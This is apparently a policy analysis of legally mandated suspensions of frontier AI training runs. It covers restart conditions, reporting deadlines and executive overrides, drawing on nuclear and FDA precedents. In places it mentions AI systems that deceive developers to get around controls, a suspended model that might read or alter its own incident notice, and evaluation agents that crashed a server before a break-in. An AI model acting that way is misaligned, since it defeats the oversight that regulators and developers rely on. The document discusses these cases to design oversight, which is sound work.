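Engineers should save a checkpoint before they halt the run, so that they keep the evidence and can resume from the same point if the alarm proves false. They should also calculate a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and file it outside the company. The idea comes from *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposes that developers file hashes with an auditor to start a waiting period. In a suspension, the hash would let an assessor confirm later that the company had handed over the right model.

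The company then has to find every copy of the model, including backups and the version staff use for programming, move them to restricted storage, and cut off most employees' access. It should keep the test logs, the training settings, and the messages in which staff discussed the result. Deleting the model would destroy evidence, and it would not stop a company that kept the data and methods from building the model again.

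Other models may have the same ability, because developers often start several runs from one checkpoint or use the same RL tasks on different models. The company should test each related run within a few days and pause any that it can't test in time.

| Activity | During the suspension |
|---|---|
| Pretraining or RL on the model | Stops |
| Training other models on its outputs | Stops |
| Staff use for programming or research | Stops |
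| Related runs | Continue only if they pass the same test |
| Repeating the test; studying the model without changing its weights | Continues on isolated computers |
| Training meant to make the model safer | Needs the regulator's permission and a separate copy |
| Security work that already depends on the model | Continues if stopping it would add to the danger |
| Serving older models to customers | Continues |

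Safety training is the hardest activity to classify, because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can also make it better at hacking. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, though they admit there are many edge cases. Their strict definition suits a suspension because the company can ask permission for a particular experiment. The exception for security work also has a practical basis. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding.

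A rule that stopped only pretraining would have had no effect on Tern, the invented model described earlier, because its pretraining was already over. RL would have continued, staff would have kept using the checkpoint, and the company could have trained a smaller successor on Tern's outputs. A forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, also suggests that pretraining delays achieve little by themselves. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

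### Slowing down or stopping

A full stop halts all work that makes a model more capable. SB 27 combines the two main alternatives, a cap on R&D compute and a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one.

Amodei prefers slowing to stopping. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. In his September essay, he also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 he saw no good use for extra time, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that period. They can learn much more from current models, and he thinks one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore proposes a legal waiting period for significantly more capable models, initially 60 to 90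 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

The proposed period would probably delay ASI by much less than a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The table compares the paper's results with the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

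| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period (Lifland) | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period (Lifland) | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
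| 15% R&D compute cap from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or a model it built, so they don't independently confirm one another. Still, they give a rough idea of what Amodei's target would require. Between 14 and 60 days, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay ((126 − 37) ÷ (60 − 14)). If that rate continued, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a waiting period of about six months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests nine months.

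Amodei objects to stopping AI development as a whole. He also wants the law to block the training of individual models, so his position is compatible with suspending a model like Tern.

The AI Futures Project wants a general pause. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is far shorter, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

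The main disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. Amodei hopes that a year or two would help greatly, while Lifland doubts that is enough, and no experiment can yet settle the question. The case for a pause also depends on how China's government would respond. If it didn't respond, the United States would have used up part of its lead. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it would be a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. The blogger felipecalerof writes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobody can time a pause precisely, and prefers limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen. A capability threshold partly solves the timing problem because the pause begins when a model reaches a stated result.

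In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks short delays are nearly worthless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where even slowing to 50 would not be enough, and thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and that nothing advances during each wait, which gives a total gain of 6 × 14 = 84 days.

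Häggström chose those assumptions to favour Amodei, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of Häggström's. His calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the proposed law, which would be close to Amodei's target, but again only if research stopped during each wait. His criticism of the 14-day period is therefore convincing. His conclusion that Anthropic should stop altogether needs more support, because a company that stops still needs some way to find out where the danger begins. Researchers could use the time to study existing models, though these may not have all the faults of later ones.

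A compute cap could gain more time than a short wait, depending on where the computing power goes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that moves computing power into safety research, with limits on how much customers lose and how long any new ability can be delayed. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research cuts the chance to 51% in the model. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research came within one percentage point of that result. A cap that only moved computing power from research to customers might therefore waste much of the opportunity. But Gan's limit on delay excludes a long stop, so we can't tell from this model what a long stop would achieve.

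A cap may also lose its effect over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of AI time horizons, provided that AI doesn't set off runaway improvement in its own software. At METR's latest pace, time horizons would then double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. But a fixed percentage cap lets research computing grow with the company's total, so after the initial cut, progress would probably return to something like its old rate unless the regulator kept lowering the cap.

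A full stop is the most direct response to a model that has met a trigger, because waiting periods and caps would both let its training continue. One objection, from annawang, is that developers would then test fewer checkpoints, but compulsory scheduled tests largely solve that problem. Waiting periods and caps are more useful before a model meets a trigger, because they slow a whole company without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

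### The reactor shutdown rule

American nuclear law requires an operator to shut down a reactor that exceeds a safety limit in its licence, such as the maximum temperature for the metal cladding around its fuel. Under 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications*, the operator must also notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, record the cause and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat, and wait for the Commission's authorization before restarting. The rule also requires automatic protection to act before the reactor reaches the limit, much as a trigger should act before an AI model reaches the capability threshold.

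The same regulation is more flexible for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel. An operator may be able to stop only the affected part of the process, and does not have to stop if stopping would make the plant less safe. An AI law could make the same safety exception for a model that already helps guard a company's network.

A 2021 accident at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test reactor in Maryland shows how the reactor rule works. On 3 February, the reactor overheated during startup because one fuel element was not latched in place, and radiation detectors triggered an automatic shutdown. According to the NRC's *Technical Evaluation Report* (2023), NIST did not report until 2 March that the fuel had exceeded its temperature limit. The delay in diagnosis did no further harm because the reactor was already off. This supports stopping a training run before settling disputes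 about the test.

The automatic settings meant to enforce the temperature limit never took effect. They tracked power, coolant flow and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor, and they worked only if every fuel element was in its proper position. A capability trigger that relies on testers to draw out a model's full ability could fail in a similar way if they don't succeed. Since a separate radiation alarm stopped the reactor, lawmakers have good reason to keep an incident trigger as well.

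NIST asked to restart its reactor on 1 October 2021 and listed seven root causes and 23 corrective actions. NRC inspectors found weaknesses in both the analysis and the proposed corrections. In August 2022 the NRC ordered further changes, some before restart and others afterwards. It authorized the restart on 9 March 2023, about 25 months after the shutdown. NIST (2023) planned several weeks of low-power testing before full operation.

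Returning to normal operation took much longer. *Return to Operations at the NIST Center for Neutron Research*, a 2025 conference presentation, explains that one to three grams of fuel debris remained in the vessel and hindered routine use, so NIST began another clean-up in 2024. The reactor restarted in August 2026, according to Physics Today's *NIST neutron source restarts after prolonged closure*.

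Opponents of a mandatory suspension could fairly cite this case. NIST's highest estimate of the dose to the public was 0.0008 millirem, less than a hundred-thousandth of the annual limit, and researchers lost their reactor for five and a half years. But repairs and cleaning caused much of the delay. The NRC's review accounts for at most the 17 months between the request and the authorization, and NIST was still sending the agency information for most of that time.

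### The clinical hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with an order called a clinical hold. Holds are discretionary, so they are a poor model for an automatic trigger, but their restart procedure is more precise than the nuclear one. Under 21 CFR 312.42, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the FDA may impose a hold if a trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. The second ground resembles a "cannot rule out" trigger, because missing evidence is enough to stop the work.

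During a hold, the company can't enrol new patients, and those already in the trial should stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), an internal manual, also provides for partial holds, which stop only some of a drug's trials.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| FDA explains the hold in writing | 30 days after imposing it |
| Company responds to every problem in the FDA's letter | None |
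| FDA tells the company if the response is incomplete | 14 days after receiving it |
| FDA continues, narrows or lifts the hold, with reasons | 30 days after receiving a complete response |
| FDA may declare the application inactive | After a year, if all its trials are still on hold |

A response is complete if it addresses every problem, whether or not it solves them, so staff can quickly return an incomplete one without judging the science. Congress imposed the 30-day deadline for a decision (Federal Register, 1998). If the FDA misses it, the trial still can't resume. The manual requires staff to tell the company how the review is going and to record why they were late, which is a rather weak remedy for a company whose trial has stopped.

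An AI law could combine the automatic stop for reactors with the FDA's deadlines. It should shorten the FDA's 30-day deadline for a written explanation, because the company already knows which test result caused the stop.

### Conditions for a restart

According to Borromeo's *NRC Approach to Considering the National Institute of Standards and Technology Request*, the NRC considered whether everyone fully understood the event at the NIST reactor, whether NIST had dealt with the damage, and whether its corrections would prevent similar events. An AI rule could adapt these three questions.

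A developer may resume suspended work only if:

1. It has explained the test result, including whether the score was genuine, which training produced the ability and which other models share it.
2. Testers have attacked its safeguards, and the safeguards have held under conditions that imitate a model past the capability threshold.
3. Reviewers whom the developer did not choose have examined the evidence and reported directly to the regulator.
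4. The regulator has approved the restart in writing, naming the checkpoint, the permitted work and a new stopping score.
5. The work resumes in stages, with a test at each stage and an immediate stop if the model reaches the new score or a safeguard fails.

To meet the first condition, NIST had to find a fault in its reactor, but an AI model may reach a trigger because its training worked as intended. The company should still be able to show, for example, whether the ability came from a particular set of RL tasks or appeared gradually throughout the run. If it can't, it has little basis for predicting what more training will do.

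The safeguards need to be tested against a stronger model than the one that was stopped, because a model can improve quickly once training restarts. In the earlier example, Tern went from 7 successes to 11 in about ten days, so it would probably pass the threshold of 10 soon after a restart. The stronger model doesn't exist yet, so testers can instead let human experts help the current one attack its restrictions. The new stopping score is necessary because Tern would otherwise meet its old trigger of 6 at every later test. The regulator should set the new score below the level at which the safeguards began to fail.

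Westover (2026) doubts that approvals like this can work in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to agree, and their approval could make a dangerous model look respectable. He also warns that waiting until a model is nearly dangerous is like waiting to brake until the car is close to a cliff.

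The safety margin is meant to address the warning about braking, though it may be too small. The doubt about approvals is harder to address. The conditions above cover only whether the company can continue training without losing control of the model or letting someone steal it, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. Testers can check isolation, access controls and monitoring by attacking them, but they have no comparably good test for whether a model would behave well if those restrictions failed. When the case for restarting depends on the model's good behaviour, the regulator should refuse, even if the stop lasts a long time.

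### Automatic expiry or a stop until approval

A suspension that ends automatically after 60 days gives a company certainty and limits the damage an incompetent regulator can do, but it also rewards waiting. Tern's developer could do nothing for 60 days, then resume with the same checkpoint and safeguards, and the model might pass the threshold within two weeks.

Progress can also surge when a suspension expires. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on training computation leads to rapid progress later if it ends suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been without it. A suspended developer could spend the 60 days improving its data and planning a larger run. Resuming training in stages would prevent some of this, but no one sets those stages if the suspension expires automatically.

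A stop that lasts until approval avoids these problems, but it can fail if the regulator is slow. Suppose the regulator has one team that can assess hacking safeguards, and each review takes 20 days. If three companies apply at once, the third waits 60 days for a decision even if its safeguards are excellent. A cautious official might also prefer never to decide, since people will blame the official for an approval that goes wrong but may not notice a needless delay. Pressure from companies could instead turn approval into a formality.

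By default, the stop should continue until the regulator approves a restart, and the regulator should have binding deadlines. If the regulator misses a deadline, the company could ask a court to order a decision within a week, but the court should not order a restart just because the regulator was late. Fees from developers could fund enough reviewers to handle several cases at once. After a year without approval, the company should have to apply again or put the checkpoint into sealed storage, so that a dangerous model doesn't stay on its ordinary computers because of an old dispute.

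### A 60-day timetable

In this version of the Tern example, the repeat test confirms the first result.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tern scores 7 against a trigger of 6. The company saves the checkpoint, halts RL, files the hash, cuts off staff access and tells the regulator. |
| 2 | The company reports that two of the tests had leaked and lists every copy and related run. |
| 4 | The company has tested the related runs and paused any that it could not test. |
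| 8 | An outside assessor repeats the test with two new systems. Tern scores 7 again. |
| 10 | The regulator sends a letter listing what the company must show. |
| 21 | The company submits its explanation and its new safeguards. |
| 24 | The regulator confirms that the response is complete. |
| 25–38 | Outside reviewers attack the safeguards and report to the regulator. |
| 41 | The regulator approves a staged restart, with a new stopping score of 14. |
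| 42 | RL resumes on a quarter of the original computers, with a test every three days. Staff still can't use the model. |
| 51 | If the safeguards have held, RL returns to full speed. |
| 60 | The regulator decides whether to allow internal use, continue the restrictions or stop the run again. |

The company has 20 days after the stop to respond. That's short, but OpenAI put new requirements in place for Astra 21 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability. A company that prepared its safeguards before the trigger could respond earlier. The regulator then has 20 days to decide, compared with the FDA's 30, but it can start preparing its review on day 1.

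The suspension is planned to last 60 days, but it doesn't end automatically on day 60. If the company takes until day 35 to respond, the decision moves to day 55. If the reviewers break through the safeguards on day 30, the company has to repair them and submit a new response, which starts another 20-day review. The RL run stays stopped in the meantime, but the company can still get some value from the idle computers by using them to serve customers or study the stored checkpoint.

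## Notifying the regulator

Tern's developer told the regulator about its test result on day 1 of that timetable, but no American or EU law now in force would have required it to. Most reporting duties apply only after something has gone wrong. A suspension rule needs three kinds of report. A developer files a forecast when it expects a model to reach a capability threshold, which gives officials time to find reviewers. It files a threshold notice when a test result has met the trigger, meaning that the model may have reached the threshold. It files an incident report when something has already gone wrong.

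### Which reports current rules require

The European Union requires forecasts, but mainly of training compute. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate a model's training compute before a large pretraining run begins, so the notice should usually arrive before the model exists. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires companies that sign it to estimate, in their safety frameworks, when a model will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. This forecast concerns ability, but it covers a company's models in general, so officials wouldn't learn from it that a particular run was approaching a higher tier.

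Almost no rules require developers to tell a regulator when a model reaches a capability threshold. A company that signs the Code must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and its risks before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy group, but by then training is largely over. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. California also requires quarterly summaries, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer that got a bad result the day after filing a summary could wait three months to report it, and at METR's pace the model's ability could grow by a factor of about 1.8 in that time.

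One federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would come closer. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* reports that the department would choose which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Tern's result might well qualify.

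Incident reports are the best developed of the three, but the definitions of an incident are narrow. New York and California recognize the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that much of what the public knows about this year's loss-of-control incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

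| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model that meets or will meet the computing threshold | 2 weeks | Meeting the threshold, or learning that the model will meet it |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
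| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Covered incident outside testing | 15 days | Becoming aware of it |
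| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capability, breach or incident | 7 days | Discovering it |
| California AB 1 (bill) | A wider range of incidents | 24 hours; 1 hour if lives are at imminent risk | Not given in the sponsor's summary |

The event that starts the clock matters as much as the deadline. In Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, the clock starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company still investigating could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. New York's reference to reasonable belief makes that argument much harder. The EU Code also covers cases where a company only reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

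Under the 24-hour deadlines in California and New York, the company must tell "an authority" suited to the incident, which could be the police. The office that understands AI might therefore not hear about it for another two days in New York or two weeks in California.

The AI Kill Switch Act's deadline is also weaker than it looks. The duty to report would begin only after the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule, and the U.S. House version excuses trivial or technical violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that reported a few days late would probably try to claim that exception.

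### How nuclear plants report

Under 10 CFR 50.72, the operator of a US nuclear power plant must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's operations centre within one, four or eight hours, depending on the urgency of the event. The one-hour deadline applies when the operator declares an emergency, or departs from its licence conditions in order to protect the public. Four-hour events include starting a shutdown that the licence requires, an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and any safety matter on which the operator plans a news release. Eight-hour events include serious damage to a main safety barrier and faults that could have stopped a safety system from working.

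The required shutdown is the closest parallel to a training suspension. The operator must report that it is shutting down but can work out the cause later. It must call again immediately if the situation gets worse, and keep the line open if the NRC asks. Many of these events also require a written report within 60 days. The operator can retract the notice if later analysis shows that the event was not reportable.

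A reactor operator can't delay declaring an emergency for long, because a companion rule requires it to be able to assess and declare one within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that conditions have passed a preset level. AI developers have no instruments as reliable as a reactor's, but the rule shows that a regulator can limit how long a company takes to decide whether to report.

### A two-stage notice

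An AI law could use the same structure. A developer would have one hour to report that it may have lost control of a model, that someone may have stolen a model's weights, or that lives are at risk. The developer would have four hours to report that a test had met the trigger, and seven days to file a forecast. Four hours is demanding but realistic for a short form, given that OpenAI gives its staff only 30 minutes to show that a critical security alarm is false.

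A fuller notice would be due by the end of the third day after the result.

| First notice | Full notice |
|---|---|
| Company, duty officer and a phone number | Names of the people responsible for each part of the response |
| Model name and checkpoint hash | Location of every copy, including backups |
| Test, score, trigger and time of the result | Full test logs, number of attempts and token budget |
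| Which work has stopped and which continues | Results for related runs, and which runs the company has paused |
| Who can still use the model, and what it can reach | Record of recent internal use, with anything unusual |
| Any sign that the model or its weights have left the company | Findings of the security check |
| Doubts about the result, in a sentence or two | Evidence for those doubts |

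The first notice should fit on a page and not require a finished investigation. California and New York ask for even less: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. That is enough for officials to open a file, but not to tell whether the danger is continuing.

Each developer should have a duty officer on call at all hours who can file a notice without asking the company's leaders. New York requires large developers to name three contacts, but their job is to answer the state's questions. The regulator also needs its own duty officer, because a model can meet a trigger at night or on a weekend.

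The secure channel should be an encrypted reporting site with a telephone line as backup, and neither should depend on systems that the model can access. A model in internal use at OpenAI can access the company's Slack messages. If a developer drafted its notice in a system like that, the suspended model might be able to read or even change it.

On receiving a first notice, the regulator should:

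1. Call back within an hour on a number registered in advance, to confirm that the notice is genuine.
2. Have a specialist check within four hours that the training has stopped, that the company has isolated the model, and whether anyone else needs a warning.
3. Appoint an outside assessor within two days.
4. Tell the company within a day of receiving the full notice whether anything is missing.
5. Send a letter by day 10 listing what the company must show before it can restart.

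Existing laws leave most of this out. The California and New York offices must review incident reports but have no deadline for doing so. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders, but these reports wouldn't contain the incidents themselves.

### When the clock starts

The notification period should start when the test software records a score that meets the trigger, whether or not anyone at the company believes the score. Staff can put their doubts in the notice. If the period started only when they agreed that the result was valid, they could delay the notice for as long as they kept arguing. A missed test counts as a positive result, so in that case the period should start when the test was due to finish.

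A model can score just below the trigger by chance. Tern's trigger is 6 successes on 20 systems. If the systems are equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 30% would average 6 but score 5 or less about 42% of the time. The rule could therefore require a forecast whenever a model scores at least half the trigger, which is 3 here. A model with a 30% success rate would score below 3 only about 4% of the time, so the developer would nearly always have to notify the regulator.

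A forecast filed when a model reaches half the trigger would also give about 3.6 months' warning if ability doubled at METR's pace. But Tern went from 2 successes to 7 between consecutive checkpoints, so its developer would have had no forecast to file. Developers should therefore send a forecast before each large pretraining run and each new stage of RL as well. A monthly report, which Mowshowitz lists among SB 27's provisions, would be a convenient place for updates.

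Some evidence will come from outside the scheduled tests. An engineer might see Tern find an unknown flaw during ordinary programming, or an employee might report a result that managers had ignored. New York's standard works well here. Once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that the model might meet the trigger, it should have 24 hours to tell the regulator and arrange an official test.

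### How notification fails

Companies will be tempted to wait for certainty, because a notice stops their training and may embarrass them. Certainty can take a long time. NIST took four weeks to report its overheated fuel, while OpenAI announced its "cannot rule out" finding on Astra the day after reaching it. A rule can encourage prompt notice by letting companies correct or retract notices without penalty, and by treating a notice only as a report of a score. The European Commission similarly does not regard incident reports as admissions of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm doubts that this principle will hold in practice. If prosecutors did use notices as admissions, company lawyers would soon want to approve every one.

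Too many reports could be as bad as too few. Suppose five developers each have two runs in progress and test them every four weeks, for a total of 130 rounds of testing a year. If each round has the 40% chance of a false alarm calculated earlier for ten tests, the regulator will receive about 52 false threshold notices a year, or one a week. If an outside team needs eight days to deal with each, as in Tern's case, one team would need 416 days to handle a year's false notices. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices that California has to make early. Grading reports by urgency helps, because officials can read a forecast the following week but must act on a threshold notice the same morning. The better remedy is to improve the tests so that they produce fewer false alarms, since requiring stronger evidence before reporting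 would also leave some real crossings unreported.

A notice can itself be dangerous. A report explaining how Tern broke into seven well-defended systems would be a useful guide for criminals. The full notice should leave out working attack code, the exact prompts and anything similar for biological weapons, and officials should examine that material on isolated computers at the company. California limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. However, both states can still forward the reports to other parts of government, where more people will see them. The regulator could publish that a suspension occurred, its date and the type of ability involved without revealing the method.

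A notice is useful only if the regulator has staff who can act on it. New York will fund its new office in the Department of Financial Services by charging large developers. But experts in hacking and biology will take time to recruit, and the companies the office oversees will want to hire the same people. A legislature should not bring the reporting duty into force until the regulator has a staffed duty desk and at least two assessment teams under contract. Otherwise companies would stop training, file their notices and be left waiting because the regulator had nobody qualified to reply.

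### From test result to official reply

This timetable fills in the first ten days of Tern's suspension.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 04:50 | The test software records Tern's sixth success, which starts the clock, and alerts the company's duty officer. |
| 05:20 | Engineers save the checkpoint and halt RL. |
| 06:00 | The test ends with 7 successes. |
| 07:15 | The duty officer files the first notice, 95 minutes before the deadline. |
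| 07:40 | The regulator's duty officer calls back and confirms that the notice is genuine. |
| 10:30 | A specialist confirms that RL has stopped and that staff can no longer use the model. |
| Day 2 | The company reports the leak of two tests and lists every copy and related run. The regulator appoints an assessor. |
| Day 4 | The company files the full notice, including results for the related runs. |
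| Day 5 | The regulator confirms that nothing is missing. |
| Day 8 | The assessor's repeat test confirms the score. |
| Day 10 | The regulator sends its letter. |

The company files its first notice before anyone discovers the leak, which turns out not to change the result. If the law had required notice only after a confirmed score, the regulator would have heard nothing until day 8, and only then would it have begun looking for an assessor, checking the model's isolation and preparing its letter.

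## Limiting executives' power to overrule a stop

Tern's timetable assumes that engineers halt RL at 05:20 and that nobody senior tells them to restart it. Leaders may want to restart it if they think the alarm is false or fear falling behind a rival. An executive override is a decision by company leaders to proceed despite a safety rule or the finding of the people who apply it. OpenAI's chief executive can make such a decision without breaking the company's safety framework, while Anthropic's chief executive needs the agreement of one colleague.

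### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final say within the group. If a chair recommended an expensive stop, the leaders could appoint someone else at the next rotation.

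The main check on these leaders is the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions in return for allowing the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, has compared those concessions with what is publicly known. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards and halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback.

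The committee's independence is limited, however. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board, and there was no public sign that his committee of part-time directors had any staff of its own. It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a training run. The concessions mention releases, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's right to approve other decisions.

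At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. An extra check is sensible here, since any company in a race can make this argument. But the chief executive and the officer, whom the check is meant to restrain, also approve the report, so they have some influence over how much it appears to rely on marginal risk.

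| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | The policy names no one, though the board keeps its ordinary powers |
| Who can change the policy? | The chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | The board, after consulting the Trust |
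| Who appoints the safety officials? | The company's leaders | The policy's governance rules don't specify |

### Routes to an override

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's leaders have ever rejected advice to stop. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company in September whether it had rejected or failed to carry out any of the board committee's recommendations. Leaders may rarely need to reject advice openly, because OpenAI treats a high test score only as a sign that a model may have crossed a threshold. The advisory group reaches its finding by "holistic judgment" and can ask for more research first, so leaders could override a stop by requesting better evidence while training continues.

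Staff can also decide against a stop without pressure from executives. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The break-in at Hugging Face followed. No executive is known to have intervened, so limits on executives alone wouldn't have prevented the break-in, though a rule that stopped the work automatically might have.

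Leaders can redefine a threshold instead of overruling a finding. Until February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold for automated research was a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new policy replaced this with a single, higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic also dropped a promise to make a full case, when a model reached the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the change, it had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold. Anthropic says the old rules gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund largely accept the company's reasons for the rewrite. By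 July the definition had changed again, and it now includes a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at up to five times their cost.

A company can also narrow what a rule covers. Critics claimed in early 2026 that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model has High capabilities, as GPT-5.3-Codex did in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied the breach, saying the requirement covered only models that could also work alone for long periods. That reading is possible because the requirement appears in an entry about long-range autonomy, but OpenAI was interpreting its own rule in its own favour. A company could similarly get around a training stop by relabelling the suspended run as safety training or a long evaluation.

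Shortening tests has a similar effect. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The last way an executive can overrule a stop is to replace the people who object. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A law firm's review later concluded that the dispute had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so his return did not override a safety finding. But it suggests that a board's formal power over a chief executive can fail when staff and investors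 want that person back.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) records that the three replied on 8 October with an open letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and others, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

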